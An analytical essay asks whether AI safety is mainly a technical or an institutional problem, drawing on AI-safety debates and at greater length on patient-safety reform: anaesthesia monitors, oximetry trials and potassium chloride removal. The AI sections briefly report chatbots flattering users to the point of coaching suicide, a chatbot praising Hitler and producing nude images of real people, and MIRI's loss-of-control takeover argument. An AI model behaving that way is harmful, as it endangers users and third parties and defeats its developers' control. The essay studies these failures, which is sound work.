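# Is AI safety mainly a technical or an institutional problem? Evidence from patient safety reform

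## The question and the background needed to answer it

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues aims nobody intended. Some people who do this work think the problem is mainly technical, because developers lack reliable methods for alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) and good ways to test whether they have succeeded. Others think it is mainly institutional, because companies and governments lack the rules, incentives and habits that would make them careful even with the methods they already have.

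These views lead to different remedies. A technical fix makes a device, drug, piece of software or AI model itself work more safely. An institutional fix changes what people and organisations do through rules, incentives, routines, training, reporting or authority. Medicine has tried both on a large scale since the 1980s, and researchers have measured many of the results. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is too new to have a similar record.

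### The argument about AI

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who moved from alignment research towards AI policy, argued in 2025 that AI safety is mainly an institutional problem. If AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world, he argued, either one coalition will monopolise it or it will spread. He expects it to spread, as earlier technologies did; even in the 1940s, when nuclear weapons might have let one country dominate the rest, none did. Once many groups hold powerful systems, some will be reckless or malicious. Alignment makes a system serve its operator, so it protects the public only if the operator is careful and well-meaning. It also protects only against harms from a single system, not against those from the combined effect of many.

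Casper's main comparison is with nuclear technology. Engineers have nearly solved its technical problems, since reactors reliably make power and warheads reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to. The danger of nuclear war persists because of how states behave. Casper expects AI safety to be a similarly never-ending struggle, and would focus on government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters. His comparison assumes that engineers can control a very capable AI system as well as they control a warhead, which has no aims of its own. The other side disputes that assumption.

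In June 2026 Casper put the view more bluntly to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He pointed to three recent failures. A version of ChatGPT flattered its users, sometimes to the point of coaching suicide. The chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and some months later it let people make nude images of others from photographs. He said that by the end of 2023 researchers understood flattery and erratic generalisation well enough to prevent the first two failures, and that preventing the third took no research. For every catastrophe that surprises a careful developer, he expects 10 or 100 from people who ignored best practice or meant harm. That ratio is a guess from a handful of cases, all involving systems too weak to do the damage that worries his opponents.

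Image generators provide better evidence for his side. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with filtered training data, filters on what users could request and no way to download the model. Casper, who has studied the trade in fake nude images, told Shapira that he has never found signs of an online community consistently using DALL-E 2 to make them. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later. Its makers had trained it on internet data that included a lot of pornography, and the trade grew from there. OpenAI's technical fix worked on its own model but did very little to protect people from having their pictures faked.

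Shapira objected that all this assumes there will be second chances. Companies fixed the chatbot faults after they appeared, but he doesn't expect that chance with a system far more capable than people. Casper thinks mistakes are easier to recover from than Shapira suggests. He added that even a sudden catastrophe would probably start with somebody skipping known precautions.

Alignment researchers had already raised a different objection in 2025, that Casper was attacking a view hardly anyone holds. One of them replied that practically everyone in alignment also worries about governance and about competition that pushes companies to cut corners. The same critic compared alignment research to the invention of high-security laboratories. Some scientists study dangerous viruses under weaker protection than the work calls for, but nobody concludes that inventing the secure laboratory was a waste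 of time, because one group has to invent the precaution and another has to get people to use it. Casper answered that he judged researchers by what they worked on, and that existing alignment methods were more likely than not good enough already. He and his critics disagree mainly about this last claim. Another critic doubted the word "never-ending", arguing that AI systems much smarter than people would change the institutions too, so today's institutional troubles might last a few decades at most.

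By 2026 Casper had gone further, telling Shapira that he would halt research on making smarter-than-human systems do what their creators want. His reason was the Jevons paradox, an economist's observation that more efficient steam engines can increase total coal use because people run them more. If alignment research makes each powerful system less risky, companies may build and release so many more of them that the total risk rises. The worry is coherent, but he offered no measurement of the effect in AI.

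Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* that any solution needs both technical and social progress, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. He calls a system efficient if it does its job as well as any other available system without using more resources, and safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want. If a system is both, people have little reason to choose a dangerous one, and society has little need to coordinate. If safe systems are less efficient, some people will choose unsafe ones, and their resources will grow faster than everyone else's.

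The size of the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems then matters a great deal. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage would multiply the unsafe investors' share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade. (If ordinary investment grows at 4% a year and unsafe investment at 40%, compounding continuously, the ratio after ten years is $e^{3.6}$, or roughly 37, which is near the lower end.) He thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10% gap, through informal agreement among researchers or modest regulation, but is unlikely to handle a tenfold one. Taking safe systems from 10% to 90% of the efficiency of unsafe ones is therefore worth more than taking them from 1% to 10% or from 90% to 100%. The thresholds are his judgement, and he gives no data for them.

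Somebody has to be willing to accept a gap in efficiency, and David Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to other safety researchers, explained why few developers would. Keeping a person in charge of decisions sacrifices more speed as systems get faster, since colleagues may take weeks to discuss a result that a machine could act on in milliseconds. A lower risk of extinction is also a common good. Everyone benefits from it, whoever pays for it, so no company has reason to spend enough on it. Krueger imagines a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. The developer would keep the money, while the rest of the world would carry nearly all of the risk. He thinks partial success at alignment may even make things worse for a while, because nobody has a reason to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better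 one is useful enough to sell before anyone has grounds to trust it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the technical side for two decades, has made the plainest recent statement that the missing method is the core of the problem. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), the field is nowhere near being able to give worthwhile goals to a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Developers train on behaviour they can observe, but they have no way to put a particular goal inside a system or verify that it is there. Many of the hardest faults will show up only in systems too capable for anyone to correct. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond aggressively. (Casper gave Shapira a figure for doom of 5% to 10%.) MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its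 president, Nate Soares, argued the same in a book that year. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes the book's thesis as loss of control by default.

Yet MIRI wants an institutional remedy. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky has said he will call the book a success if it helps to bring about a treaty that shuts AI down. MIRI's governance team has drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban training runs above $10^{24}$ computing operations, monitor those above $10^{22}$, and keep any group of more than 16 top-end chips in facilities open to inspectors. Scher and colleagues prefer a halt in development over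 ordinary regulation because regulators do not know how to align advanced AI either, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist. Conversely, Casper, whose diagnosis is institutional, still spends about half of his research effort on technical safeguards.

### What "mainly" can mean

Some of this disagreement is about the word "mainly", which can refer to causes, to requirements or to the best use of extra effort. Casper's "10 or 100" is about causes. He claims that most failures will happen because somebody ignored a known precaution. The critic who cited secure laboratories was talking about requirements, and a method can be indispensable even if few accidents come from the lack of it. On the best use of extra effort, Casper told Shapira that the level of risk matters less than how far a given action can lower it. Christiano's efficiency gap is a way to work out where such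 an action would be worthwhile.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. Suppose safety requires a working method and people who use it. A working method exists with probability 0.9, and if it exists people use it with probability 0.2, so the chance of safety is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Of the 0.82 chance of failure, 0.72 comes from people not using a method that exists and 0.10 from having no method, so nearly nine failures in ten have an institutional cause. Method and use are still both necessary, since the chance of safety falls to zero if the probability of either does. The best place to spend depends on what each improvement costs. If the same sum could raise the probability of use by one percentage point (which adds 0.009 to the chance of safety) or the probability of a working method by eight (which adds 0.016), it should go to the method, even though most failures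 are institutional.

Christiano stresses that a method gets used more when it places little burden on its users, which the multiplication leaves out. A better method can therefore raise both numbers at once. In hospitals, for example, if the connector on a tube does not fit the wrong socket, nobody has to remember which tube goes where.

### How medicine stopped blaming individuals

The patient safety movement is the effort, mostly since the 1990s, to reduce the harm that medical care does to patients. Lucian Leape (2021) tells its history as a participant in *Making Healthcare Safe*. He was a paediatric surgeon who joined the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large investigation of injuries to patients in New York hospitals. The study defined an adverse event as harm to a patient caused by care rather than by illness. According to Donald Berwick, who wrote the book's foreword, the study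 also showed that the vast majority of these injuries were preventable.

Leape then took up the work of the psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* appeared in 1990. Reason and others had studied slips and lapses as a normal product of how the mind works. In Leape's book, Berwick points out that forgetting to set an alarm clock has the same cause as forgetting a critically ill patient's drug, though the first is a nuisance and the second can be a disaster. If people will always forget things, a hospital that depends on their remembering will keep hurting patients, however conscientious its staff. Leape brought this idea to doctors in a 1994 article, "Error in Medicine".

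The public heard of the problem in late 1999, when the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. The report estimated that errors in care killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in US hospitals. People compared the toll to a jumbo jet crashing every day, but many doctors did not believe the estimate. In a 2005 review, *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, Leape and Berwick acknowledged that a substantial minority of clinicians and of the public still doubted it. They thought it might well be too low, because infections caught in hospital, most of them preventable, accounted for more than 90,000 deaths a year on their own. Neither man was disinterested (Leape had sat on the committee behind the report), and the true number remained uncertain.

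The report's explanation of the deaths had more influence than the number. According to Leape and Berwick, the idea that bad systems, not bad people, lead to most injuries had become a mantra in health care within five years. But the idea also met resistance. Most people still believed that the cure for bad care was to get rid of bad doctors, and some critics feared that a focus on systems would excuse careless doctors. Inside hospitals, doctors valued their independence and feared lawsuits. More than 50 specialties and subspecialties had to work with each other and with an equally large array of other health professions.

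Blaming systems leaves open what to change in them. A hospital can buy different equipment, or it can reorganise the ward. American policy soon favoured equipment. Congress gave $50 million a year for patient safety research from 2001, and by 2004 it had reserved almost all of the money for studies of information technology. Leape and Berwick thought Congress had seriously misunderstood the range of research the problem needed, and warned that it was depriving new researchers of funding to study anything else.

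### The hierarchy of safety measures

To choose what to change, safety engineers generally rank measures by presumed strength, based largely on how little each relies on human attention. Haller (2013), in *Improving patient safety in medicine*, describes a five-step version of this ranking, with examples from daily life and anaesthesia.

| Step, strongest first | Everyday example | Hospital example |
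|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | No smoking in restaurants | Giving up the anaesthetics chloroform and halothane |
| Safeguarding technology | A train that stops unless the driver presses a button at intervals | Oxygen and nitrous oxide connections that do not interchange |
| Warnings and alarms | A road sign before a sharp bend | Colour labels on syringes |
| Training and procedures | The driving licence | Set procedures for a patient whose airway is hard to open |
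| Protective equipment | A motorcycle helmet | Covers over a patient's eyes during surgery |

The train's button and the gas connections are forcing functions, designs that make the dangerous action impossible or at least hard. A warning or reminder leaves the action possible, so it works only if somebody notices and obeys it. Training works only if staff still follow it when they are tired or rushed, and it has to be repeated as new staff replace those who leave. Hospital versions of the ranking often put training at the bottom.

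Hospitals mostly choose safety measures from the weaker end of the ranking. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 measures that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after a systematic search for hazards. Thirty-five were administrative, a low-ranked category that includes training, meetings, new roles and reorganised wards. Six involved engineering, and one replaced hazardous equipment. *A scoping review of patient safety research* found only six interventions in Ireland. Three were education or training, and none was a forcing function or automation.

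There are two reasons to be cautious about concluding from the ranking that technical fixes beat institutional ones and that hospitals keep picking the wrong kind. First, the ranking rests on presumed effectiveness, and Liberati and colleagues doubt that the presumption holds in hospitals. "Training" covers both a dull lecture and a realistic team rehearsal, which do not have equal effects. If staff do not know how to carry out a procedure, teaching them may do more than any device. Second, the ranking leaves out whether managers and influential doctors back a measure, which affects whether anyone carries it out.

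The other reason is that a strong measure isn't necessarily a technical one. Restaurants became smoke-free because governments passed laws. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* classes as strong an electronic record that lets only doctors of a certain rank authorise changes to the criteria for calling emergency help. The software enforces a rule about authority. Adopting strong measures also takes institutional work. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* notes that they often require an overhaul of the whole institution, whereas repeating a course for somebody who has already taken it does nothing about the problem. The hierarchy is best treated as a list of predictions that need testing.

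### Telling a fix from a trend

Testing them turned out to be hard. Leape and Berwick listed impressive results from hospitals that had changed their practices, such as 93% fewer surgical wound infections with an antibiotic protocol and 62% fewer cases of pneumonia among patients on ventilators with a package of precautions. A single colleague had given them both figures in private correspondence. There were few large controlled studies of such changes.

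A study that only compares a hospital before and after a programme cannot separate the programme's effect from the secular trend, the change that was happening anyway. In patient safety this trend is often strong because hospitals launch programmes against a problem when concern about it is already widespread, and by then other hospitals are acting on it in their own ways. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015) describe this as a rising tide in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*.

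One of their examples is a programme to improve care in American HIV clinics. In clinics that took part, the proportion of patients with the virus under adequate control rose from 41% to 52%. In a before-and-after study, the programme would have appeared to add 11 percentage points. But in comparison clinics the proportion rose from 44% to 50%, and the 5-point difference between the two rises could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.18). Even this comparison is imperfect, since only 25 of the 40 comparison clinics supplied enough data. In another example, a Boston hospital redesigned its routines for three common operations and its patients went home much sooner, but so did patients at neighbouring hospitals without the programme. The average hospital stay nationwide was also falling, from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995.

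A programme's measures may work even when a study finds no benefit from the programme. If the programme and comparison hospitals both improve, the programme may have added nothing to what every hospital was already doing. To check for this general improvement, or "rising tide", Chen and colleagues suggest looking for improvement in hospitals outside the study and for improvement that began before the programme did. They distinguish it from contamination, in which the comparison hospitals copy the programme. In an evaluation of the Safer Patients Initiative, a British hospital programme, copying was very unlikely because the researchers chose the comparison hospitals afterwards, so those hospitals could not have known of their role. Nursing observations improved markedly in both groups, at the same rate. A programme that shows no benefit under such conditions might still help in a country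 where hospitals are not already making similar changes.

A stepped introduction avoids leaving some hospitals out of a promising programme, which can be awkward. Every group of hospitals eventually gets the programme, but the groups start at different times, in random order. In any given week, the groups still waiting serve as the comparison for those that have started, and the same trend affects both. Statisticians call this design a stepped wedge, and *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* describes it briefly.

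The design has a trap in it. Early in the study most groups are waiting and by the end none are, so if researchers simply pool all the results with the programme and all the results without it, they are largely comparing later months with earlier ones. The secular trend comes straight back in. The remedy is to estimate the trend separately. In the basic statistical model that Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, examine, the outcome for patient $l$ in group $i$ during period $j$ is

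$$Y_{ijl} = \beta_0 + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + u_i + e_{ijl}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting level and $\beta_j$ is the secular trend, which has a separate value for each period. $X_{ij}$ is 0 before a group starts the programme and 1 afterwards, so $\theta$ is the programme's effect. The term $u_i$ accounts for lasting differences between groups, and $e_{ijl}$ for differences between individual patients. If $\beta_j$ is left out, the estimate of $\theta$ includes the trend as well as the programme's effect.

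Hemming and colleagues show how adjusting for time can change a trial's result, using a trial of a training package for midwives. The package promoted membrane sweeping, a procedure that makes it less likely that doctors will have to induce labour. Ten teams in two English hospitals began the training at different times between March and November 2012, and the study covered 2,864 women. The training appeared to increase the use of the procedure, but the estimated effect reversed direction after adjustment for time. The basic model still assumes that every group follows the same trend, which may be false when hospitals differ. Hemming and colleagues offer versions that relax this assumption. The same team reviewed 32 published trials with this design and found that only 17 clearly allowed for the secular trend in their main result.

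## Anaesthesia: better monitors and the standards that required them

Anaesthetists acquired new rules along with their new devices, and their patients' death rate had already been falling for decades, although anaesthesia is usually cited as a safety problem that technology solved. The specialty's reform began well before the wider patient safety movement, and *To Err Is Human* held it up as a model. According to *Patient Safety*, an article for American anaesthetists, that report credited them with cutting deaths from two in every 10,000 anaesthetics to one in 200,000 or 300,000, which would be a fall of 40 to 60 times. *Pulse oximetry*, a teaching page from OpenAnesthesia, states that few advances have changed the safety of surgery as much as the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood.

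### How patients lost oxygen

General anaesthesia weakens or stops breathing, and anaesthetists often paralyse the patient's muscles too. Oxygen then has to travel from a cylinder or wall pipe through hoses to the anaesthetic machine, then through a breathing circuit and usually a tube in the windpipe. If any part of this supply fails, the patient can't gasp or complain. Brain damage begins within minutes, and an anaesthetist who is looking elsewhere may notice only when the heart falters.

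Malpractice claims show which parts of anaesthesia care failed. Of the 1,541 American claims in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), 522 concerned breathing, and in 85% of those the patient died or suffered brain damage. The most common cause was inadequate ventilation, meaning that too little gas moved in and out of the lungs (38%). In another 18% the breathing tube had gone down the gullet instead of the windpipe, and in 17% the anaesthetist had struggled to place it. Faults in the gas equipment led to fewer claims but similarly severe harm. *Patient Injuries from Anesthesia Gas Delivery* cites an earlier review of 72 such cases, in which the most common cause was a breathing circuit that had come apart or been connected wrongly. Three-quarters of the 72 ended in death or permanent brain damage.

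Different devices protect different links. At the supply end, incompatible connectors keep nitrous oxide out of the oxygen line, and interlocks stop the machine from delivering a mixture with too little oxygen. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the gas the patient breathes out. The lungs give off carbon dioxide with every breath and the stomach gives off hardly any, so a missing signal shows within a few breaths that the tube is in the gullet. The signal also disappears if the circuit disconnects. At the far end, the pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger or an ear. Oxygenated blood absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from deoxygenated blood, and the device uses the part of the signal that pulses to estimate the oxygen level in the arteries. It warns later than the capnograph but responds to a failure at any link.

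Hospitals later tried the idea behind the connectors on drug tubing. The connectors rank above the monitors in the hierarchy of safety measures because a monitor only gives a warning, and too many warnings can dull attention. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* (Islam and Auerbach) cites a study of intensive care units in which an alarm went off every 37 minutes and 72% of alarms called for no change in treatment. The oximeter can also be wrong. *APSF Statement on Pulse Oximetry and Skin Tone* (Feldman and Lane-Fall, 2021) reports an analysis in which it missed low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients.

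### The rules and the people who paid for accidents

*The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports that in the early 1980s American anaesthetists were 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid out for injuries to patients. Their premiums rose sharply. Harvard's hospitals insured themselves, so the institution that could have prevented an accident also paid for it. When their insurance body asked whether anaesthetic accidents were preventable, a committee of anaesthetists reviewed past claims and incidents and concluded that more careful monitoring would prevent many of them.

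As a result, nine Harvard hospitals adopted compulsory standards in mid-1985. The standards, set out in *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), required an anaesthetist to stay with the patient throughout and measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. They also required a continuous heart tracing, continuous checks on breathing and circulation by methods from a list, an oxygen analyser on every machine and an alarm for disconnected circuits. National insurance data showed that even these basics had been missing in many accidents, though most anaesthetists probably thought they had been doing all this for years. Casper sees the same pattern in AI.

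Eichhorn and his co-authors had expected doctors to resist compulsory standards, but the doctors did not. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in 1986. The first version did not require the new monitors, but later revisions added the pulse oximeter and then the capnograph. Although the national standards were voluntary, nearly every American anaesthetist came to follow them, and they became the measure of competent care. Islam and Auerbach point out that the society had only speculative evidence of benefit when it introduced the standards.

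Some of the evidence for the later revisions came from insurers. In 1984 the society's president, Ellison Pierce, started a project to study closed malpractice claims, which insurers have finished handling. Serious accidents were too rare for any one hospital to learn much from its own, but the insurers' files held hundreds of them, with medical records, witness statements and expert opinions. Of the first 900 claims, 14 involved young, healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped under spinal anaesthesia. Six had died and the rest had brain damage, although their doctors had responded appropriately by the standards of the time. The project therefore advised giving adrenaline earlier. By 1999 the project had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurers.

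The claims also supported the case for monitors. In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anaesthetists reviewed 1,097 bad outcomes and judged that extra monitoring could have prevented 31.5% of them. An oximeter and a capnograph together might have prevented 93% of that group. The cases judged preventable had cost insurers 11 times as much as the others. The reviewers made these judgments in hindsight and could assume devices that did not exist when the accidents happened. Cheney, who chaired the committee responsible for the project, thinks claims can suggest explanations but cannot be used to test them. Nobody knows the total number of anaesthetics from which the claims arose, many injured patients never sue, and a claim takes about five years to close.

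The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, founded in 1985, kept attention on anaesthesia safety between insurance crises. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, explains that it could bring together groups that disagreed about money and politics, which a professional society could not easily do. Its newsletter went to every anaesthetist and nurse anaesthetist in the country. In 13 years it spent about $1.5 million on research grants, which led to 159 publications, though Gaba thinks the researchers it trained may have mattered more than their findings. The foundation also held that whichever policy looks safer at face value should stand until there is clear and convincing data that the alternative is equally safe.

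Unlike Krueger's imaginary AI developer, who could leave the risk to everyone else, anaesthetists in the 1980s got the bill from courts and insurers.

### What the trials found

Eichhorn later counted the accidents at the nine Harvard hospitals. In more than a million anaesthetics between 1976 and 1988, there were 11 major accidents caused by anaesthesia alone. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after the standards came in, but the fall was not statistically significant. The standards were in force for about a quarter of the period, so with a steady caseload and unchanged risk one would expect two or three accidents in that time, and seeing only one could easily be luck. The series also has no comparison hospitals, so even with larger numbers it could not separate the effect of the standards from the long-term trend.

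The best test of a monitor is a Danish trial that randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not, in the operating theatre and the recovery room. Staff with an oximeter diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often, and responded by giving more oxygen and more of the drug that reverses opioids. Yet 10% of the oximeter group had complications after surgery, against 9.4% of the others, and equal numbers died in hospital. Twelve patients in the oximeter group showed signs that the heart muscle was short of blood during surgery, against 26 in the control group. That may be a real benefit, but it was one favourable result among many comparisons. Even so, 80% of the anaesthetists felt more secure with the oximeter, and 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event.

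The 19-fold figure measures how often staff detected low oxygen. Patients in the control group presumably ran short of oxygen at least as often, but nobody saw it. Smaller trials avoided this problem by attaching oximeters to everybody and hiding the readings from the staff treating the control group. Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, reviewed these trials along with the Danish one for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found five studies with 22,992 participants, too different to combine. Low oxygen was less common when staff could see the readings; in the recovery room, the rates differed by a factor of 1.5 to three. But the reviewers found no evidence that oximetry changed how patients fared, and called its value "questionable".

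For deaths, at least, the trials were far too small to settle the matter. Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues (2012), in *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries*, estimate that in richer countries in the 1970s and 1980s anaesthesia alone killed 32 patients per million. At that rate one would expect fewer than one such death among all 20,802 Danish patients. A perfect device could not have shown a benefit. The usual approximation for the number of patients needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in risk from $p_1$ to $p_2$, is

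$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

If the oximeter halved the risk from 32 to 16 per million, a trial would need about 1.5 million patients in each group, or 3 million in all. Islam and Auerbach likewise suspected that an adequate trial might not be feasible. It's also too late to run one in a country where the standards require an oximeter for every patient.

Small sample size is a weaker explanation for the result on complications. Pedersen and colleagues say the studies were large enough to show a reduction, and by the same sort of calculation the Danish trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 9.4% to 8.3%. But many complications of surgery, such as infected wounds, have little to do with a few minutes of low oxygen, so the overall rate could hide a large effect on the complications that do. The trials also took place where care was already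 good, and Pedersen and colleagues think oximeters might help more where it is not.

### How far deaths fell

Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. Their estimates, in deaths per million anaesthetics, are the best available.

| Deaths per million | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia the only cause, richer countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
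| Anaesthesia the only cause, poorer countries | no data | 101 | 141 |
| Anaesthesia a contributing cause, richer countries | 684 | 234 | 85 |
| Anaesthesia a contributing cause, poorer countries | 326 | 432 | 467 |
| Any cause, richer countries | 10,467 | 1,982 | 1,095 |

In richer countries, deaths from anaesthesia alone fell by about 90% between the first and second periods, then by about a fifth between the second and third, which could be due to chance. Cheney dates the clinical use of oximeters and capnographs to the mid-1980s, and the Harvard standards date from the same time. Most of the second period came before then, so the monitors and standards can't explain most of the 90% fall. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest that the causes were better training, drugs and techniques, more careful selection of patients, cleaner surgery and better intensive care, but the studies lacked the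 detail to test these ideas.

The row for contributing causes gives stronger evidence for the reforms of the 1980s. It shows a further fall of nearly two-thirds after they came in, even though surgeons were operating on sicker patients. The estimate depends on judging whether anaesthesia contributed to a death, and studies differ in how they judge this and in how long after surgery they count deaths. In poorer countries neither measure improved. Wealthier countries can spend more on both equipment and training, and the data can't separate their effects. Poorer countries also do proportionately more emergency surgery, which is riskier.

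Other estimates vary widely. Haller compiles a series of studies in which the anaesthetic death rate falls about 100-fold between the 1950s and 2005, to one in 249,321, but warns that their definitions differ. In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) reviewed the literature from 1966 to 2000 and concluded that mortality had been fairly stable in recent decades and that the evidence did not support the claimed decline. He found only one study with a rate as low as the one in *To Err Is Human*, and it counted only deaths during surgery, in relatively healthy patients, with anaesthesia as the sole cause. In his own two hospital networks in the 1990s, an anaesthetist's error contributed to about one death per 13,000 anaesthetics, which is close to the 85 per million in the table and roughly 15 to 23 times the rate in *To Err Is Human*. His criticism of that report's rate holds up well, but his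 doubt that there was any decline at all is harder to defend against the larger set of studies that Bainbridge and colleagues assembled ten years later.

The malpractice claims offer some indirect support for the monitors. Cheney found that death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s. Among these severe injuries, the share due to inadequate ventilation fell, and the share due to tubes placed in the gullet fell by less. An oximeter or capnograph can reveal both problems. The share due to difficulty in placing the tube, which neither device does much about, stayed roughly constant. This is what one would expect if the monitors worked. But these are shares of claims, not rates of injury, and Cheney says they cannot establish the cause. Claims over gas equipment also fell, to 1% of the total in the 2000s according to *Patient injuries from anesthesia gas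 delivery equipment*. Better-designed machines and better monitoring probably both helped. Oximeters and capnographs probably save some lives, but nobody has measured how many.

### Why anaesthetists acted

Gaba attributes this specialty's early start mostly to people and incentives. As anaesthesia grew more technical, it attracted abler staff, including some with engineering backgrounds who borrowed ideas from aviation. It also tends to appeal to cautious people, because it is dangerous and cures nothing by itself. The malpractice crisis then got the attention of ordinary practitioners as well as enthusiasts. He thinks the most important factor was leaders who were willing to admit that patients were being harmed and to study the harm like any other medical problem. Gaba had reasons to favour this explanation, since he was the foundation's secretary and had earned royalties on patient simulators,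 one of the innovations he praises. His account is also a retrospective one of a single specialty, with no comparison to show which factor mattered.

He nonetheless called the glass of anaesthetic safety only half full. He acknowledged that no study of the monitors had been large enough to prove that they improved outcomes. Even with modern monitors attached, patients still died after a breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Many clinicians did not understand their equipment well, and some worked when they were too tired or ill to do so properly. He had also heard reliable accounts of anaesthetists at reputable hospitals leaving the room while their patients lay paralysed on a ventilator, 15 years after Harvard had forbidden it.

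## Drug errors: removing the hazard and computerising the prescription

A monitor only helps if the anaesthetist is in the room to respond to it. Some measures against drug errors don't rely on staff in this way, because they take a dangerous drug away or make it hard to inject in the wrong place. Others give staff another warning to read or another step to carry out. Hospitals have used all of these measures since the 1990s, with very different results.

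### Potassium on the ward

Patients with too little potassium in their blood may need potassium chloride, which staff normally dilute and give slowly. A quick injection of the concentrated solution can stop the heart. People have given such injections after mistaking the solution for something else. *Evaluation of the implementation of the alert* (Lankshear, Sheldon and colleagues, 2005) explains that nurses use salt water to flush drip lines and sterile water to dissolve antibiotics, and that manufacturers sold concentrated potassium in plastic ampoules much like those used for both. *Intravenous POTASSIUM CHLORIDE can be fatal if given inappropriately* (Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, 2003) describes a patient whose drip had become painful. Somebody took what looked like salt water from the cupboard to flush it. The patient stopped breathing within minutes, and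 staff could not revive her.

The US Food and Drug Administration first tried a warning. In 1991, after 40 to 50 deaths, it required black tops and new labels on every vial of potassium chloride. According to Relias Media's *Keep close tabs on your KCl*, patients kept dying, including two 80-year-old women in Californian hospitals that stored the drug on patient floors.

The alternative is to keep the concentrate off the ward. The pharmacy supplies bags of pre-diluted potassium, so a nurse who reaches for salt water in a hurry can't pick up the concentrate by mistake. Leape called this remedy "excruciatingly simple" and one of the best examples he knew of a forcing function, in a statement that the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2003) printed with its warning.

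A hospital with a good pharmacy could remove concentrated potassium from its wards on its own authority. Brauer and Rendell-Baker (1990) reported in *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse* that their hospital had done so after a patient died. They could think of no situation on the wards or in the operating rooms where somebody would need the concentrate immediately. Other doctors disagreed, since a very low potassium level can also kill and needs urgent correction. Of the 20 English and Welsh hospital trusts that Lankshear and colleagues studied, 19 had taken some action before the national order, but only one had done everything the order would require.

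In the United States, the Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits hospitals, issued a warning about potassium in February 1998. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, it made its removal mandatory for accredited hospitals through a goal published in 2002. In England and Wales, the new National Patient Safety Agency issued its first alert, on potassium, in July 2002 and gave hospitals until the end of October to comply. Pharmacists told Lankshear and colleagues that the alert gave authority to what they had already been urging. It also helped that the change required no new skills and little money.

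In the three months after the deadline, auditors searched the drug cupboards, trolleys and work surfaces of 207 clinical areas. They found concentrated potassium in five areas that had no permission to keep it, only one of which was a general ward. Lankshear and colleagues report this as 98% compliance, but their total includes areas that did have permission. Of the 125 areas without permission, 120 (96%) had no concentrated potassium. Only 11 of the 37 junior doctors they interviewed had heard of the alert, but the other 26 were unlikely to pick up an ampoule by mistake because nearly all the areas without permission no longer kept any.

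The same alert also required areas that kept the drug to record its use, with a second signature. Unlike removal, this depended on staff attention. The auditors found recording errors in 20 of the 87 areas that held potassium, a failure rate of 23%, against 4% for removal. The comparison is a little harsh on the record-keepers, because a single missing signature counted as a failure. One intensive care unit refused to sign the register, saying that staff already signed for the drug elsewhere and had no time to do it again.

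Removal caused new problems and was often incomplete. One pharmacy waited three months for diluted bags. Some hospitals bought stronger ready-mixed solutions, which can also do harm, and one consultant injected such a solution rapidly into a vein. Intensive care and heart surgery units kept the concentrate because their patients' potassium can fall quickly. *Intravenous potassium chloride prescribing and administration practices in Victoria* cites a 2006 survey of 25 hospitals in that Australian state, which found that 23 had cleared their general wards but only five, all rural, had removed the ampoules completely. Errors still occur where potassium is used. *Evaluating the Severity of Reported Potassium-Related Errors* found 440 potassium incidents among 7,623 medication reports from critical care, although most did little or no harm.

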